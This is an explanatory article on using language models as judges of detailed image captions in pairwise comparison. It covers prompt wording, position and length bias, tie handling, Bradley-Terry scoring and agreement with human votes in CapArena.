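# Language Models as Judges of Image Captions in Pairwise Comparison: Prompts, Position Bias and Output Format

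## How a model judges two captions and how verdicts become a ranking

Vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that take images as well as text as input, now write paragraph-long captions describing what an image shows. To rank these models, researchers need a way to decide which of two captions of an image is better. People are slow at this. In *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 142 seconds on average for each vote. Researchers therefore often use another language model as a judge, which receives both captions and replies with the better one. Its reply may also depend on the wording of the question, the order of the captions and the format in which it has to answer.

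### Short captions, detailed captions and the older metrics

For years, captioning research worked with single sentences. Captions in COCO, the dataset used in much of that research, average 11.3 words, according to *DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024). The captions in the DOCCI dataset, also written by people, average 135.9 words and 7.1 sentences, and mention an average of 17.7 objects, counting parts such as tyres. One describes a parked 1950s Chevrolet, including the rust in the crevices of the grille, the brick that keeps the car from rolling and the wording of the sign on the barber shop behind it. Such detail changes the judging task considerably, because two detailed captions can each be right about different things and each be wrong somewhere, whereas a single sentence is mostly right or wrong about a scene.

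Two kinds of automatic metric predate language-model judges, and both handle detailed captions poorly. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and CIDEr count the words and short word sequences that a caption shares with human-written reference captions. They therefore give low scores to good captions that are worded differently from the references, and can give high scores to bad captions that reuse their words, as *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) pointed out. *IC3* (2023) gives the example of a caption that joins two references with no shared wording. It scores poorly because, against each reference, the half taken from the other is surplus. *CLIPScore* instead measures the caption's similarity to the image directly, without references. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, to turn the image and the caption into one vector each. The score is 2.5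 times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, with negative values set to zero. But CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), about three or four sentences, and *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) showed that it relies most on the earliest ones. *Long-CLIP* (2024) puts the length that CLIP really uses at no more than 20 tokens, and most of a detailed caption comes after that.

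### What the judge sees and what it must answer

A language model can judge captions without seeing the image. In *CLAIR* (Chan, Petryk and colleagues, 2023), the judge reads a candidate caption alongside several reference captions and rates, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that they describe the same image. The judge depends entirely on the references, so it cannot tell whether a detail that none of them mentions is true or invented. Chan and colleagues also found that when both captions in a pair were correct, the model often could not tell from the text alone which was better.

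A VLM judge receives the image and can check a caption's details against it, at least as far as it perceives the image correctly, so references become optional. Cheng and colleagues ran one judge both with a human description as extra help (reference-based) and without one (reference-free).

CLAIR uses pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one candidate caption and gives it a number. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two candidates together and names the better one or declares a tie. Both methods can be applied to the same material. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) includes one prompt for choosing which of two captions describes an image better and another for giving a score between 0 and 1.

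The usual argument for comparing captions in pairs is that it needs no shared scale. Cheng and colleagues first had annotators grade single captions from 1 to 5, but gave this up because most captions covered the main content of the image, and the annotators could not settle on precise grades and agreed poorly with one another. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had website visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across many people. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people often find comparing easier than rating.

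These reasons all concern people, but there is some direct evidence that models share the difficulty. In *GenArena* (2026), VLM judges matched human choices more often when they compared two candidates than when they scored each alone, and one judge's answers also varied less over five repeated runs. Those candidates were generated images and videos, so the result is at most suggestive for captions. Chan and colleagues suspected in 2023 that CLAIR would discriminate better if the model could choose between two captions, but they did not test this.

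Pairwise comparison has its own drawbacks. Ten models form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the number of judgments grows quickly. Unlike a single candidate, a pair also has an order, which can lead to position bias, a tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt.

### One comparison from start to finish

Take a photograph of a brown dog asleep at the left end of a grey sofa. A closed laptop lies on the next cushion and a striped blanket hangs over the armrest. The floor in front of the sofa is bare. Model A writes a short caption:

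> A brown dog sleeps on a grey sofa next to a closed laptop.

Model B writes a longer one:

> A brown dog sleeps curled up at the left end of a grey sofa. A closed laptop rests on the cushion beside it, and a striped blanket hangs over the armrest. A water bowl stands on the floor in front of the sofa.

Everything in the short caption is true. The long caption correctly adds the blanket, the dog's posture and its place on the sofa, but it also adds a water bowl that is not in the image. Researchers call such an invented detail a hallucination.

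To compare two captions, a program assembles a prompt containing the photograph, an instruction to decide which caption is better, usually some criteria, and the captions under neutral labels such as "Caption 1" and "Caption 2". The prompt omits the names of the models that wrote the captions and ends by specifying the answer format. The prompt in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (2025), for instance, permits exactly three outputs: the first response is better, the second is better, or a tie. Cheng and colleagues ask for two lines, a reason and then a judgment.

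The judge now generates its answer token by token. Suppose the short caption comes first, and the judge writes that Caption 2 has more detail but describes a bowl that is not in the image, and then, on the second line, that Caption 1 is better. A program finds the judgment line, matches it against the three permitted answers and stores "first". If it finds no permitted answer, it records a parse failure and the comparison produces no verdict. (Other prompts ask for JSON, a text format of named fields that a program can read directly.) Finally, the program looks up which model wrote the first caption, here model A, and adds a win for model A and a loss for model B to the tally. The procedure repeats for each image, often several hundred times.

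A second judge could prefer the long caption in this example without misreading anything, because it describes much more of the scene and gets only one item wrong. The photograph does not determine how many accurate details make up for an invented bowl. Unless the prompt specifies this, the judge falls back on preferences it learned in training.

### From verdicts to scores

The simplest summary of a model's tally is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60%. In their automated benchmark, Cheng and colleagues instead add one point for a win, subtract one for a loss and add nothing for a tie. The score is therefore wins minus losses, which is 20 for this model. If every model has the same number of comparisons N, both methods produce the same ranking, because wins minus losses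 equals N × (2 × win rate − 1).

Win rates become misleading when models meet opponents of different strength, a problem that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes for Chatbot Arena. Three models are enough to show it. Suppose a judge has produced these verdicts, without ties:

| Pair | Comparisons | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | A wins 60, B wins 40 |
| B and C | 100 | B wins 90, C wins 10 |
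| A and C | 0 | none |

Model A has won 60% of its comparisons. Model B has won 130 of its 200, or 65%, so it ranks above A even though it lost to A in their direct comparisons. Half of B's comparisons were against the weak model C, and A was never compared with C.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, corrects for this. It gives each model i a score s_i and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

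P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. In practice the scores have to be estimated from the verdicts, so a program searches for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. In the example, the solution is easy to find by hand. A's 60% win share against B corresponds to a lead of ln(60/40), about 0.41, and B's 90% share against C to a lead of ln(90/10), about 2.20. With B's score set at 0, A gets 0.41 and C gets −2.20, which puts A first. The scores also imply that A would beat C in about 93% of comparisons, though no judge has compared the two.

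Only the differences between scores matter. Adding five points to all three models' scores would not change any probability, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero. The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) handles them in a common way, by counting each tie as half a win for each side before the fit. Some systems replace the verdict with the probability that the judge assigns to each answer, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a "soft" version of Bradley-Terry for such data. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, have a similar formula but change after every match, so they depend on the order of the matches. Chatbot Arena began with Elo and later switched to Bradley-Terry.

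*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison by Liusie, Raina, Fathullah and Gales found the two methods almost identical when the judge had compared every pair. Bradley-Terry had a small, consistent advantage when the judge had compared only some pairs.

Neither method can correct bias in the verdicts. The formula above has no term for a caption's position or length. If a judge favors long captions, Bradley-Terry will give high scores to models that write long captions, and more verdicts will only narrow the error bars around those scores.

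### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable to the extent that it gives the same verdict on the same input, and valid to the extent that its verdicts reflect the quality of the captions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes these terms from measurement theory in the social sciences and connects reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. Averaging over many comparisons reduces random error but not systematic error.

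A judge that always answers "Caption 1 is better" is perfectly reliable but useless. A judge that picks the caption without the water bowl in seven runs out of ten is unreliable on that pair, but if its errors are random it could still rank models well over several hundred images. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that neither reliability nor usefulness sets a bound on the other. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 models and 541,000 judgments, found that high agreement between repeated runs often masked severe position bias, a milder form of the first judge's behaviour.

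Judges can also make a different systematic error by favouring their own captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and then score their own and each other's captions. All 12 still favoured their own after the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall. The study used pointwise scoring of short captions, but repeating the scoring would not have removed the bias. Definitions of reliability vary, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes validity and resistance to bias in the term, which makes it harder to describe a judge that is consistently wrong.

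Some kinds of evidence on judges tell us more about these two properties than others. Published prompts show what researchers asked for, but not how the judges applied the instructions. Tests against human votes come closest to measuring validity if the votes are sound, but Chehbouni and colleagues give reasons for doubt, such as vague criteria that annotators read differently. Judges can also agree with labels without assessing the right quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, scorers blind to the quality in question reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. An order swap, which shows the judge the same pair with the candidates exchanged, needs no human votes. A changed verdict shows an effect of position once repeated runs in one order have ruled out chance, but it does not show which verdict was right. Statistical models estimate the size of such an effect under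 their own assumptions, and ablations, which remove or alter one component at a time, give better evidence of its cause. Format experiments can show that a required output format changes verdicts, though a new format often brings new wording with it. Audits of failed outputs count the comparisons missing from the tally but cannot recover their verdicts. Much of the evidence of every kind comes from judges of text answers or generated images, which did not have to check a paragraph against a photograph, so its numbers apply only loosely to detailed captions.

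## What published judge prompts ask for

Some phrases in current judge prompts come from a template for judging chatbot answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents the template along with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. The template opens by telling the model to act as an "impartial judge" and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions. It then lists six unranked criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must not let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names influence it. It must write a short explanation, then give its verdict as a letter in double square brackets: A or B for the better assistant, or C for a tie. The user's question and the two answers come at the end of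 the prompt, with lines marking where each answer starts and stops.

A prompt for comparing captions has to address the same points, with a photograph in place of the question, but some of the template's instructions do not suit captions. The template asks the judge to consider depth and level of detail, which usually take more words, but also to disregard length. Extra words that may be padding in a chatbot answer are often additional detail in a detailed caption, and the template has no rule for telling the two apart. Accuracy is also only one of six criteria, so a judge could accept a vivid detail that is not in the photograph.

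### Which lines of the template made a difference

Zheng and colleagues tested several changes to the wording of their judge prompt. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, which produced pairs of similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. They measured position consistency, the share of pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

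A shortened prompt left out the warning about order, the request for an explanation and similar instructions. GPT-4's consistency fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, a difference of two pairs, and Claude-v1's fell from 23.8% to 22.5%, a difference of one pair. GPT-3.5 was consistent on six fewer pairs. Because the shortened prompt omitted several instructions at once, even that drop is weak evidence about the warning's effect. With the full prompt, GPT-4 still favoured the first answer on 30% of the pairs, so the warning did not remove the bias.

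When the researchers renamed the two assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, because it had partly been favouring the name "Assistant A". The number of pairs GPT-4 judged consistently changed by only one.

The warning about length also did not stop the weaker judges from preferring padded answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. With what was apparently the same template, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

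Adding three sample judgments to the prompt, one for each possible verdict, had a larger effect on consistency, which reached 77.5% for GPT-4. Its agreement with human votes stayed about the same, and the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive.

Making the judge work out the answer itself produced the clearest gain. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments with the default template. The number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt supplied a reference solution. Both prompts also reduced the six criteria to correctness and helpfulness, which may explain part of the improvement. In one of the remaining failures, GPT-4's own solution repeated an arithmetic error from one of the answers it was judging.

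These judges date from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently. The mathematics result also depends on each problem having one right answer, and a photograph of a dog on a sofa has no single right caption.

### CLAIR: a score and a reason in JSON

CLAIR, the text-only metric by Chan and colleagues, is a simpler prompt written for captions from the start. After a sentence that states the task come the candidate and reference captions, one per line with a dash in front. The prompt closes by asking for the score from 0 to 100, in JSON with two fields, "score" and "reason". A reply might look like this:

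`{"score": 85, "reason": "Both describe a dog asleep on a grey sofa."}`

The prompt gives no criteria, examples or warnings. A caption presumably loses points if it contradicts the references or describes only a small part of the scene, but the prompt leaves the size of the deduction to the model.

A language model writes its output from left to right, so when the score comes before the reason, the model has already fixed the score by the time it writes the reason. The reason can then describe the score but not improve it. With PaLM, one of the three models they used, Chan and colleagues guaranteed this order by writing the opening brace and the word "score" themselves and letting the model continue.

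They also described how their program parses replies. It looks for the first pair of braces and tries to read the contents as JSON, which worked for 99.997% of replies from GPT-3.5, 99.991% from Claude and 99.94% from PaLM. If the JSON is malformed, the program takes any sequence of digits in the reply as the score and records the reason as "Unknown". If there are no digits, it sends the prompt again several times at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. Replies without digits were typically refusals in which the model explained that it could not see the image. If the retries also fail, the caption gets a score of 0, which happened three times in several hundred thousand calls. The digit rule keeps nearly every caption in the results, though it could in principle pick up a number never meant as a score.

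CLAIR compares two captions by scoring each separately and picking the one with the higher score. Chan and colleagues tested this on PASCAL-50S, which contains 4,000 pairs of short captions with human choices, using five reference captions per image. With GPT-3.5, CLAIR matched the human choice on 99.5% of the pairs in which one caption belonged to a different image, 89.8% of those with a human and a machine caption, 73.0% of those with two machine captions, and 52.4% of those with two correct human captions, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On these last pairs, averaging the scores of all three models raised agreement to 57.7%, while RefCLIPScore, a metric that uses the image as well as the references, reached 64.5%.

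The overall result, 81.9% for the three models together, therefore somewhat overstates how well CLAIR would rank good captioning models. Most pairs in such a ranking have two captions that fit the image, and CLAIR was weakest on those pairs. Chan and colleagues' idea of having the model choose directly between the two captions would let it compare them, but still without access to the image.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment provides limited evidence on this idea. In one variant, the judge saw both answers together but scored each one instead of naming the better one. GPT-4's position consistency fell from 65.0% to 51.2%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 46.2% to 55.0%. These results don't favor either form of answer in general, because the two judges changed in opposite directions and the figures measure consistency, not accuracy.

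### How much an invented object counts

In the sofa example, the long caption has more correct detail but also mentions a water bowl that isn't in the image. Published prompts for judges that see the image lead to different verdicts on this pair, and some don't determine a verdict.

In *WildVision*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a website where visitors ask two anonymous VLMs about an image and vote for the better answer. They also use GPT-4o as a judge on 500 of these questions, some of which are requests for a description. Their prompt instructs the judge to write its own answer before looking at the other two. The judge then compares both with its own, corrects mistakes, and considers whether each is helpful, relevant, concise and, where it matters, creative, and whether it leaves out anything important. The prompt has no rule for weighing a mistake, such as the water bowl, against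 an omission, such as the missing blanket, so the verdict depends on the judge.

The judge uses its own answer as a reference, as does the Arena-Hard judge for text answers described in *JudgeBench* (2024). For captions this carries some risk. If the judge's caption also mentions a water bowl that isn't in the image, it will confirm the candidate's error. And since Koyama and colleagues found that VLMs favour their own captions, the judge may favour whichever candidate resembles the caption it wrote. Neither effect has been demonstrated for this prompt, but the gains on mathematics questions are not evidence against them.

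Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote a stricter prompt for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They needed captions for nearly 200 million people in web images, with each person marked by a red frame, and used GPT-5.1 to choose among four captioning models on 500 examples. The prompt ranks four criteria in order: faithfulness to what is visible, absence of invented or unverifiable claims, correct detail, and good language. If only one caption contains a faithfulness error, the other wins. The short sofa caption would therefore beat the long one, however many correct details the long one added.

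That rule is clear, but a model that writes short, cautious captions could win a large share of its comparisons, because a ten-sentence caption has many more chances for a mistake than a one-sentence caption. The prompt also restricts the judge to the person inside the frame, although the captioning models had instructions to describe the context as well. A judge that follows the restriction closely gives no credit for an accurate description of the background. Under this prompt, InternVL3-8B won 75.6%, 63.0% and 58.2% of its comparisons with the other three models, and Girrbach and colleagues chose it for the full dataset. It is not possible to tell from the win rates which of the rules produced them.

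*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) takes a third approach, asking the judge to list the differences between two captions. Its prompt is part of a method for training a model to write detailed captions, and the judge compares each new caption with one by Gemini 3 Pro. For each difference, the judge records what each caption claims, which claim the image supports, and the type and severity of any error in each caption. False claims have severity 3, missing secondary facts 2 and faults of style 1. Vague wording such as "possibly red" counts as an error if the image clearly shows the colour. At the end, the judge names a winner or a tie.

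The training program ignores the named winner and calculates a reward from the errors. In one version, the reward for caption A is

R = 1/2 − 1/2 × (E_A − E_B) / (W × D)

where E_A and E_B are the two captions' errors weighted by severity, W is the largest weight and D is the number of differences. A reward above 1/2 means that caption A made fewer or milder errors. (The program limits the fraction to values between −1 and 1, and treats pairs without any difference separately.)

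Suppose the weights equal the severity levels and the judge finds three differences in the sofa captions: the dog's posture and place, the blanket, and the bowl. The short caption, as A, has two omissions worth 4 points in total, and the long caption has one invention worth 3. The short caption's reward is 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/9, or about 0.44, so the long caption wins. But if the judge treats posture, place and blanket as a single difference, the short caption has 2 points against the long caption's 3 and its reward rises to about 0.58, which reverses the verdict even though the judge saw the same things in the photograph.

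Still, *ClaimDiff-RL* has the most relevant experiment on judging criteria, because its judge worked on detailed captions. The researchers trained the same captioning model in two ways, using either their list of differences or prompts that asked for one overall score from 0 to 10. The scoring prompts included the instructions to penalise hallucination more than omission and not to reward length by itself. Training on these scores quickly reduced invented claims, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. Training on the listed differences kept the captions longer and gave a better balance between invented claims and omissions.

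This weakness would show up less strongly in an ordinary ranking, because training pushes a model to exploit whatever the judge rewards. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Gemini 3 Pro both judged the captions during training and counted the errors on the 160 test images, with human captions as a guide. The new caption always came first in the *ClaimDiff-RL* prompt. A constant preference for one position would distort a ranking, but it would largely cancel out in training, where the new captions' scores are compared with one another.

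### Warnings, ties and reasons

The five prompts differ in their other parts as well:

| Prompt | Length and order | Tie | Reasoning | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Ignore both | Allowed, no rule | Short explanation first | Letter in double brackets |
| Chan and colleagues | No instruction | None, as captions get separate scores | After the score | JSON with score and reason |
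| Lu and colleagues | Prefer concise answers; no instruction on order | Middle of five grades | Own answer and comparison first | One of five labelled grades |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Prefer concise wording; no instruction on order | Allowed, with rules | Silent | One of three bare labels |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | No instruction | Allowed, no rule | List of differences first | Fixed headings ending in the winner |

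An earlier GPT-4V prompt by Lu and colleagues repeats the MT-Bench warnings about order, length and names almost word for word. Their later prompt has none of these warnings and makes conciseness a criterion. That favours the shorter of two equally good answers, whereas under the MT-Bench template length should not affect the judgement.

A judge that returns only a label may still have reasoned first. Girrbach and colleagues tell GPT-5.1 to think silently and run it at medium reasoning effort, which lets it reason at length before its visible reply. An older model without this hidden stage would give an immediate verdict under the same instruction. With only a label, readers also can't see when a judge chose a caption because it misread something.

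Most of these prompts should cover ties in more detail. Girrbach and colleagues call for a tie when the captions are indistinguishable, have similarly severe errors, or are both largely wrong. Zheng and colleagues didn't tell their judge when to declare a tie, but they asked their human annotators to use the tie button sparingly, so the judge had slightly different instructions from the people it was supposed to match.

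Judges can declare ties at a very different rate from people. On WildVision's 500 questions, GPT-4o declared a tie in 2% to 10% of comparisons, depending on the model, while visitors to the website called 28.5% of their comparisons either a tie or a case of two bad answers. These were different comparisons, but a direct test of GPT-4V also suggests that judges and people disagree about ties. GPT-4V could vote for either side, a tie or "both bad", and its votes matched the visitors' 57% of the time, compared with 78% when only left and right votes were counted. Extra options make agreement harder in any case, but Lu and colleagues also found that GPT-4V and the visitors agreed least on ties.

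### The same question in different words

Researchers who want the same thing from a judge seldom word the instruction identically. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often a change in wording alone changes the judge's answer. They took 880 items from datasets with human labels and wrote five instructions for each of four tasks. In the task closest to caption comparison, the judge chooses the better of two chatbot answers. In one instruction they ask which response is better, and in another they tell the judge to pick the stronger response.

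Each item went to the judge four times, twice under one wording and twice under another. The repeats are necessary because a judge sometimes contradicts itself even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

and a negative result means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. They left judges out of a task's average if they agreed with themselves on fewer than 90% of its items, since such judges have little agreement left to lose.

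Across 20 judges, rewording the prompt lowered agreement on the chatbot answers by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The average drop was 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages, 5.7 for deciding whether a statement is true, and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Judges differed widely. Gemma 4 31B gave the same verdict under both wordings on 99.6% of the chatbot pairs. Llama 4 Scout did so on 84.6%, compared with 93.8% when the wording stayed the same.

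Bellibatlu and colleagues set 2 points as the smallest effect that matters in practice. Many of their judges come from the same few companies and are probably alike. Once the researchers allowed for this, only the effects on truth and coherence were clearly larger than 2 points. For the two pairwise tasks, the average effect may be too small to matter. Much of the large effect on coherence came from the rating scale. When the researchers reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low", the effect shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points, since a five-point scale has more boundaries where a judge's answer can change. WildVision's five grades may therefore be more affected than a choice between two captions, though the study didn't test this.

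There is reason to expect larger effects with captions, because the rewordings were very mild and left the criteria unchanged, and a clear majority of human voters had preferred one answer in each chatbot pair. Two good captions of the same photograph are often more closely matched. Bellibatlu and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Abel Yagubyan that repeated each judgment 50 times and found that an equivalent template changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. That study used only two judges, both from one provider.

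However, some of the measured effect comes from unreadable answers, which were counted as disagreements, rather than from changed judgments. Two of the five instructions for comparing passages asked for A or B without telling the judge to write nothing else. In that task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 32.7% of the prompts on one side of the comparison and 12.2% on the other. Also, no independent person checked that the paired wordings mean the same thing. This is a serious concern because the researchers had to withdraw an earlier version of the benchmark in which one question reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no".

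### A complete prompt for the two sofa captions

The following prompt puts these parts together for the photograph of the dog. The line numbers are not part of it.

```text
1  Which of the two captions below describes this photograph better?

2  [photograph]

3  --- Caption 1 ---
   A brown dog sleeps on a grey sofa next to a closed laptop.
   --- Caption 2 ---
   A brown dog sleeps curled up at the left end of a grey sofa.
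   A closed laptop rests on the cushion beside it, and a striped
   blanket hangs over the armrest. A water bowl stands on the
   floor in front of the sofa.
   --- End of captions ---

4  Check every statement in both captions against the photograph.
   List the false statements, and the visible details that only
   one caption mentions.

5  An invented object, or a wrong number, colour or position,
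   is worse than a missing background detail. If only one caption
   has such an error, choose the other one, unless it omits a
   main object.

6  In all remaining cases, choose the caption with more correct
   detail.

7  Words that add no correct detail do not make a caption better.

8  Answer "tie" only if these rules do not separate the captions.

9  After your list, finish with exactly one of these lines and
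   write nothing after it:
   Verdict: Caption 1
   Verdict: Caption 2
   Verdict: tie
```

A judge that sees the photograph correctly should list the water bowl as a false statement, and the posture, the place on the sofa and the blanket as details that only Caption 2 mentions. Caption 1 has no error and names the dog, the sofa and the laptop, so line 5 makes it the winner. Not all of these lines have the same support:

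| Line | Basis | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Custom | Any clear wording would do, but it should stay fixed for the whole ranking, because Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording changes some verdicts. |
| 2 | Experiment, indirect | Without the image, CLAIR was close to chance on pairs of correct human captions. |
| 3 | Experiment on labels, custom for the rest | Claude-v1 favoured the name "Assistant A". This shows that labels can matter, not that numbers are the best ones. The dividing lines are customary. |
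| 4 | Experiment, indirect | Listing differences gave better-balanced captions than a single score when *ClaimDiff-RL* used both for training. That test did not measure whether individual verdicts improved. |
| 5 | Custom | The priority of errors over omissions is a decision about what a good caption is. The exception for main objects is there to stop nearly empty captions from winning. |
| 6 | Custom | Without this line, a caption could gain nothing from being detailed. |
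| 7 | Custom | Similar instructions failed to prevent a preference for padding in two older judges, so this line states the aim but offers little protection. |
| 8 | Custom | It gives the tie a definite meaning. How strictly judges apply such a rule is unknown. |
| 9 | Custom for the labels, reasoned for the order | The list can influence the verdict only if it comes first. The ban on further text makes the last line easy for a program to find. |

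Line 5 is the most debatable. Someone who wants captions for image search might accept an occasional invented object in exchange for many more correct details, and could reverse the verdict by changing only this line. For a blind reader who relies on the caption to move around the room, the invented bowl would be much worse than the missing blanket.

The prompt does not assign the role of an impartial judge, which is customary but untested here. It also doesn't ask the judge to write its own caption first, since the evidence for doing so comes from problems with a single correct answer. It omits sample judgments because, although they might make the verdicts more consistent, they did not bring GPT-4 closer to human votes in Zheng and colleagues' test. It leaves out the warning about order because GPT-4's verdicts changed little with a shorter prompt that lacked it, and because swapping the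 order of the captions addresses position bias more directly.

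## Tests against human votes

Careful rules in a prompt are useful only if the judge picks the captions people would pick. The main test of this for detailed captions is CapArena. Between October 2024 and February 2025, Cheng and colleagues collected 6,522 human votes on pairs of captions. They then had language models and older metrics judge the same pairs.

### How people voted in CapArena

Fourteen VLMs described photographs from DOCCI, and the dataset's own human captions were ranked alongside them as a fifteenth entry. More than ten annotators, mostly graduate students in language processing, saw two captions at a time without model names and voted for one or for a tie. The platform more often picked pairs of models whose order was still uncertain, so that each vote reduced the uncertainty in the ranking as much as possible. It also discarded votes cast in under five seconds.

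Cheng and colleagues switched from grades to comparisons because annotators applied the 1 to 5 scale inconsistently. Their new guidelines told annotators to check precision (colours, numbers, positions, postures) and informativeness ("an otter" is more informative than "a small animal"), and to heavily penalise mentions of objects clearly absent from the image. To decide, annotators could imagine describing the image to a visually impaired person, or ask themselves what image the caption would lead them to picture. If two captions were equally informative, they were to treat the shorter one as better or at least no worse. They could declare a tie when the choice was really difficult.

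The judges received almost the same text as the human voters, but without the guideline that warned people about length. The omission may not matter much, since instructions to ignore length did little to help the weaker judges in Zheng and colleagues' padding test.

GPT-4o ranked first in the human votes with a rating of 1171, followed by the human captions (1142), Gemini 2.0 Flash (1141) and InternVL2-26B (1139). LLaVA-1.5-7B came last with 638. Gaps of one or two points are too small to establish an order, so even an ideal judge might rank the next three after GPT-4o differently.

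### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

Cheng and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. Caption-level agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the human vote, where a tie counts as a verdict. For model-level agreement, the researchers replaced every human vote with the judge's verdict, calculated a new ranking of the models and measured its Spearman correlation with the human ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

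They also sorted the pairs into four difficulty levels by how far apart the two models were in the human ranking. Level 1 contains clear mismatches, such as GPT-4o against LLaVA-1.5, and level 4 contains near equals, such as GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| | All pairs | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Model-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second annotator | 0.683 | 0.810 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.620 | – |
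| GPT-4o | 0.628 | 0.740 | 0.647 | 0.572 | 0.557 | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o with a human reference | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.663 | 0.559 | 0.560 | 0.943 |
| Always the longer caption | 0.585 | 0.672 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 0.521 | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.657 | 0.582 | 0.536 | 0.530 | 0.785 |
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | 0.266 | 0.308 | 0.362 | 0.355 | −0.574 |

METEOR is a word-overlap metric that also accepts synonyms. CLIPScore, which did well on short captions, ranks these models in nearly the wrong order.

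Always picking the longer caption requires neither the image nor any understanding of the text, yet GPT-4o beats this rule by only 4.3 percentage points. People may have good reasons to prefer longer captions, which usually cover more of an image. Still, a judge could match well over half of the votes by rewarding length alone.

The annotators' own agreement is also uncertain. It was 0.683 on a sample of 100 pairs from each level, but 0.782 in an earlier check on 400 randomly chosen pairs. Cheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. Different handling of ties could account for it. The mix of easy and hard pairs is probably not the reason, because GPT-4o's overall agreement is almost exactly the average of its agreement at the four levels, which suggests that the levels are about equally large.

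Nor is 0.683 the most that a judge could reach. Suppose there are no ties, and each annotator independently gives the verdict that most people would give with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

and an agreement of 0.683 implies a p of about 0.80. A judge that always found the majority view would therefore match about 80% of individual votes. GPT-4o is further from that than from the other annotators.

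An invented example shows why its ranking can still be so good, and how the two measures can differ. People compare captions from three models in pairs, on 100 images per pair, without ties. Judge X reverses 30% of the human verdicts at random. Metric Y matches every human verdict except 30 of model A's wins over model B, which it gives to B, perhaps because B writes longer captions.

| | Human votes | Judge X | Metric Y |
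|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70–30 | 58–42 | 40–60 |
| B against C | 70–30 | 58–42 | 70–30 |
| A against C | 80–20 | 62–38 | 80–20 |
| Agreement with the votes | – | 70% | 90% |
| Total wins for A, B, C | 150, 100, 50 | 120, 100, 80 | 120, 130, 50 |

Judge X is wrong three times as often as metric Y, but it still ranks the models correctly because its errors affect them all equally. The errors only shrink the gaps between models, so X needs more images to separate two close ones. Metric Y wrongly ranks model B first, and more images would not fix this because its errors favor B.

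The same reversal occurs among the real metrics. METEOR agrees with slightly more votes than VDC-Score does (0.576 against 0.557), but VDC-Score's ranking is closer to the human one (0.890 against 0.785). VDC-Score turns the reference caption into questions and checks whether the new caption answers them. Cheng and colleagues also compared each model's win rate under a judge with its win rate under human votes, and found an average error of 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR.

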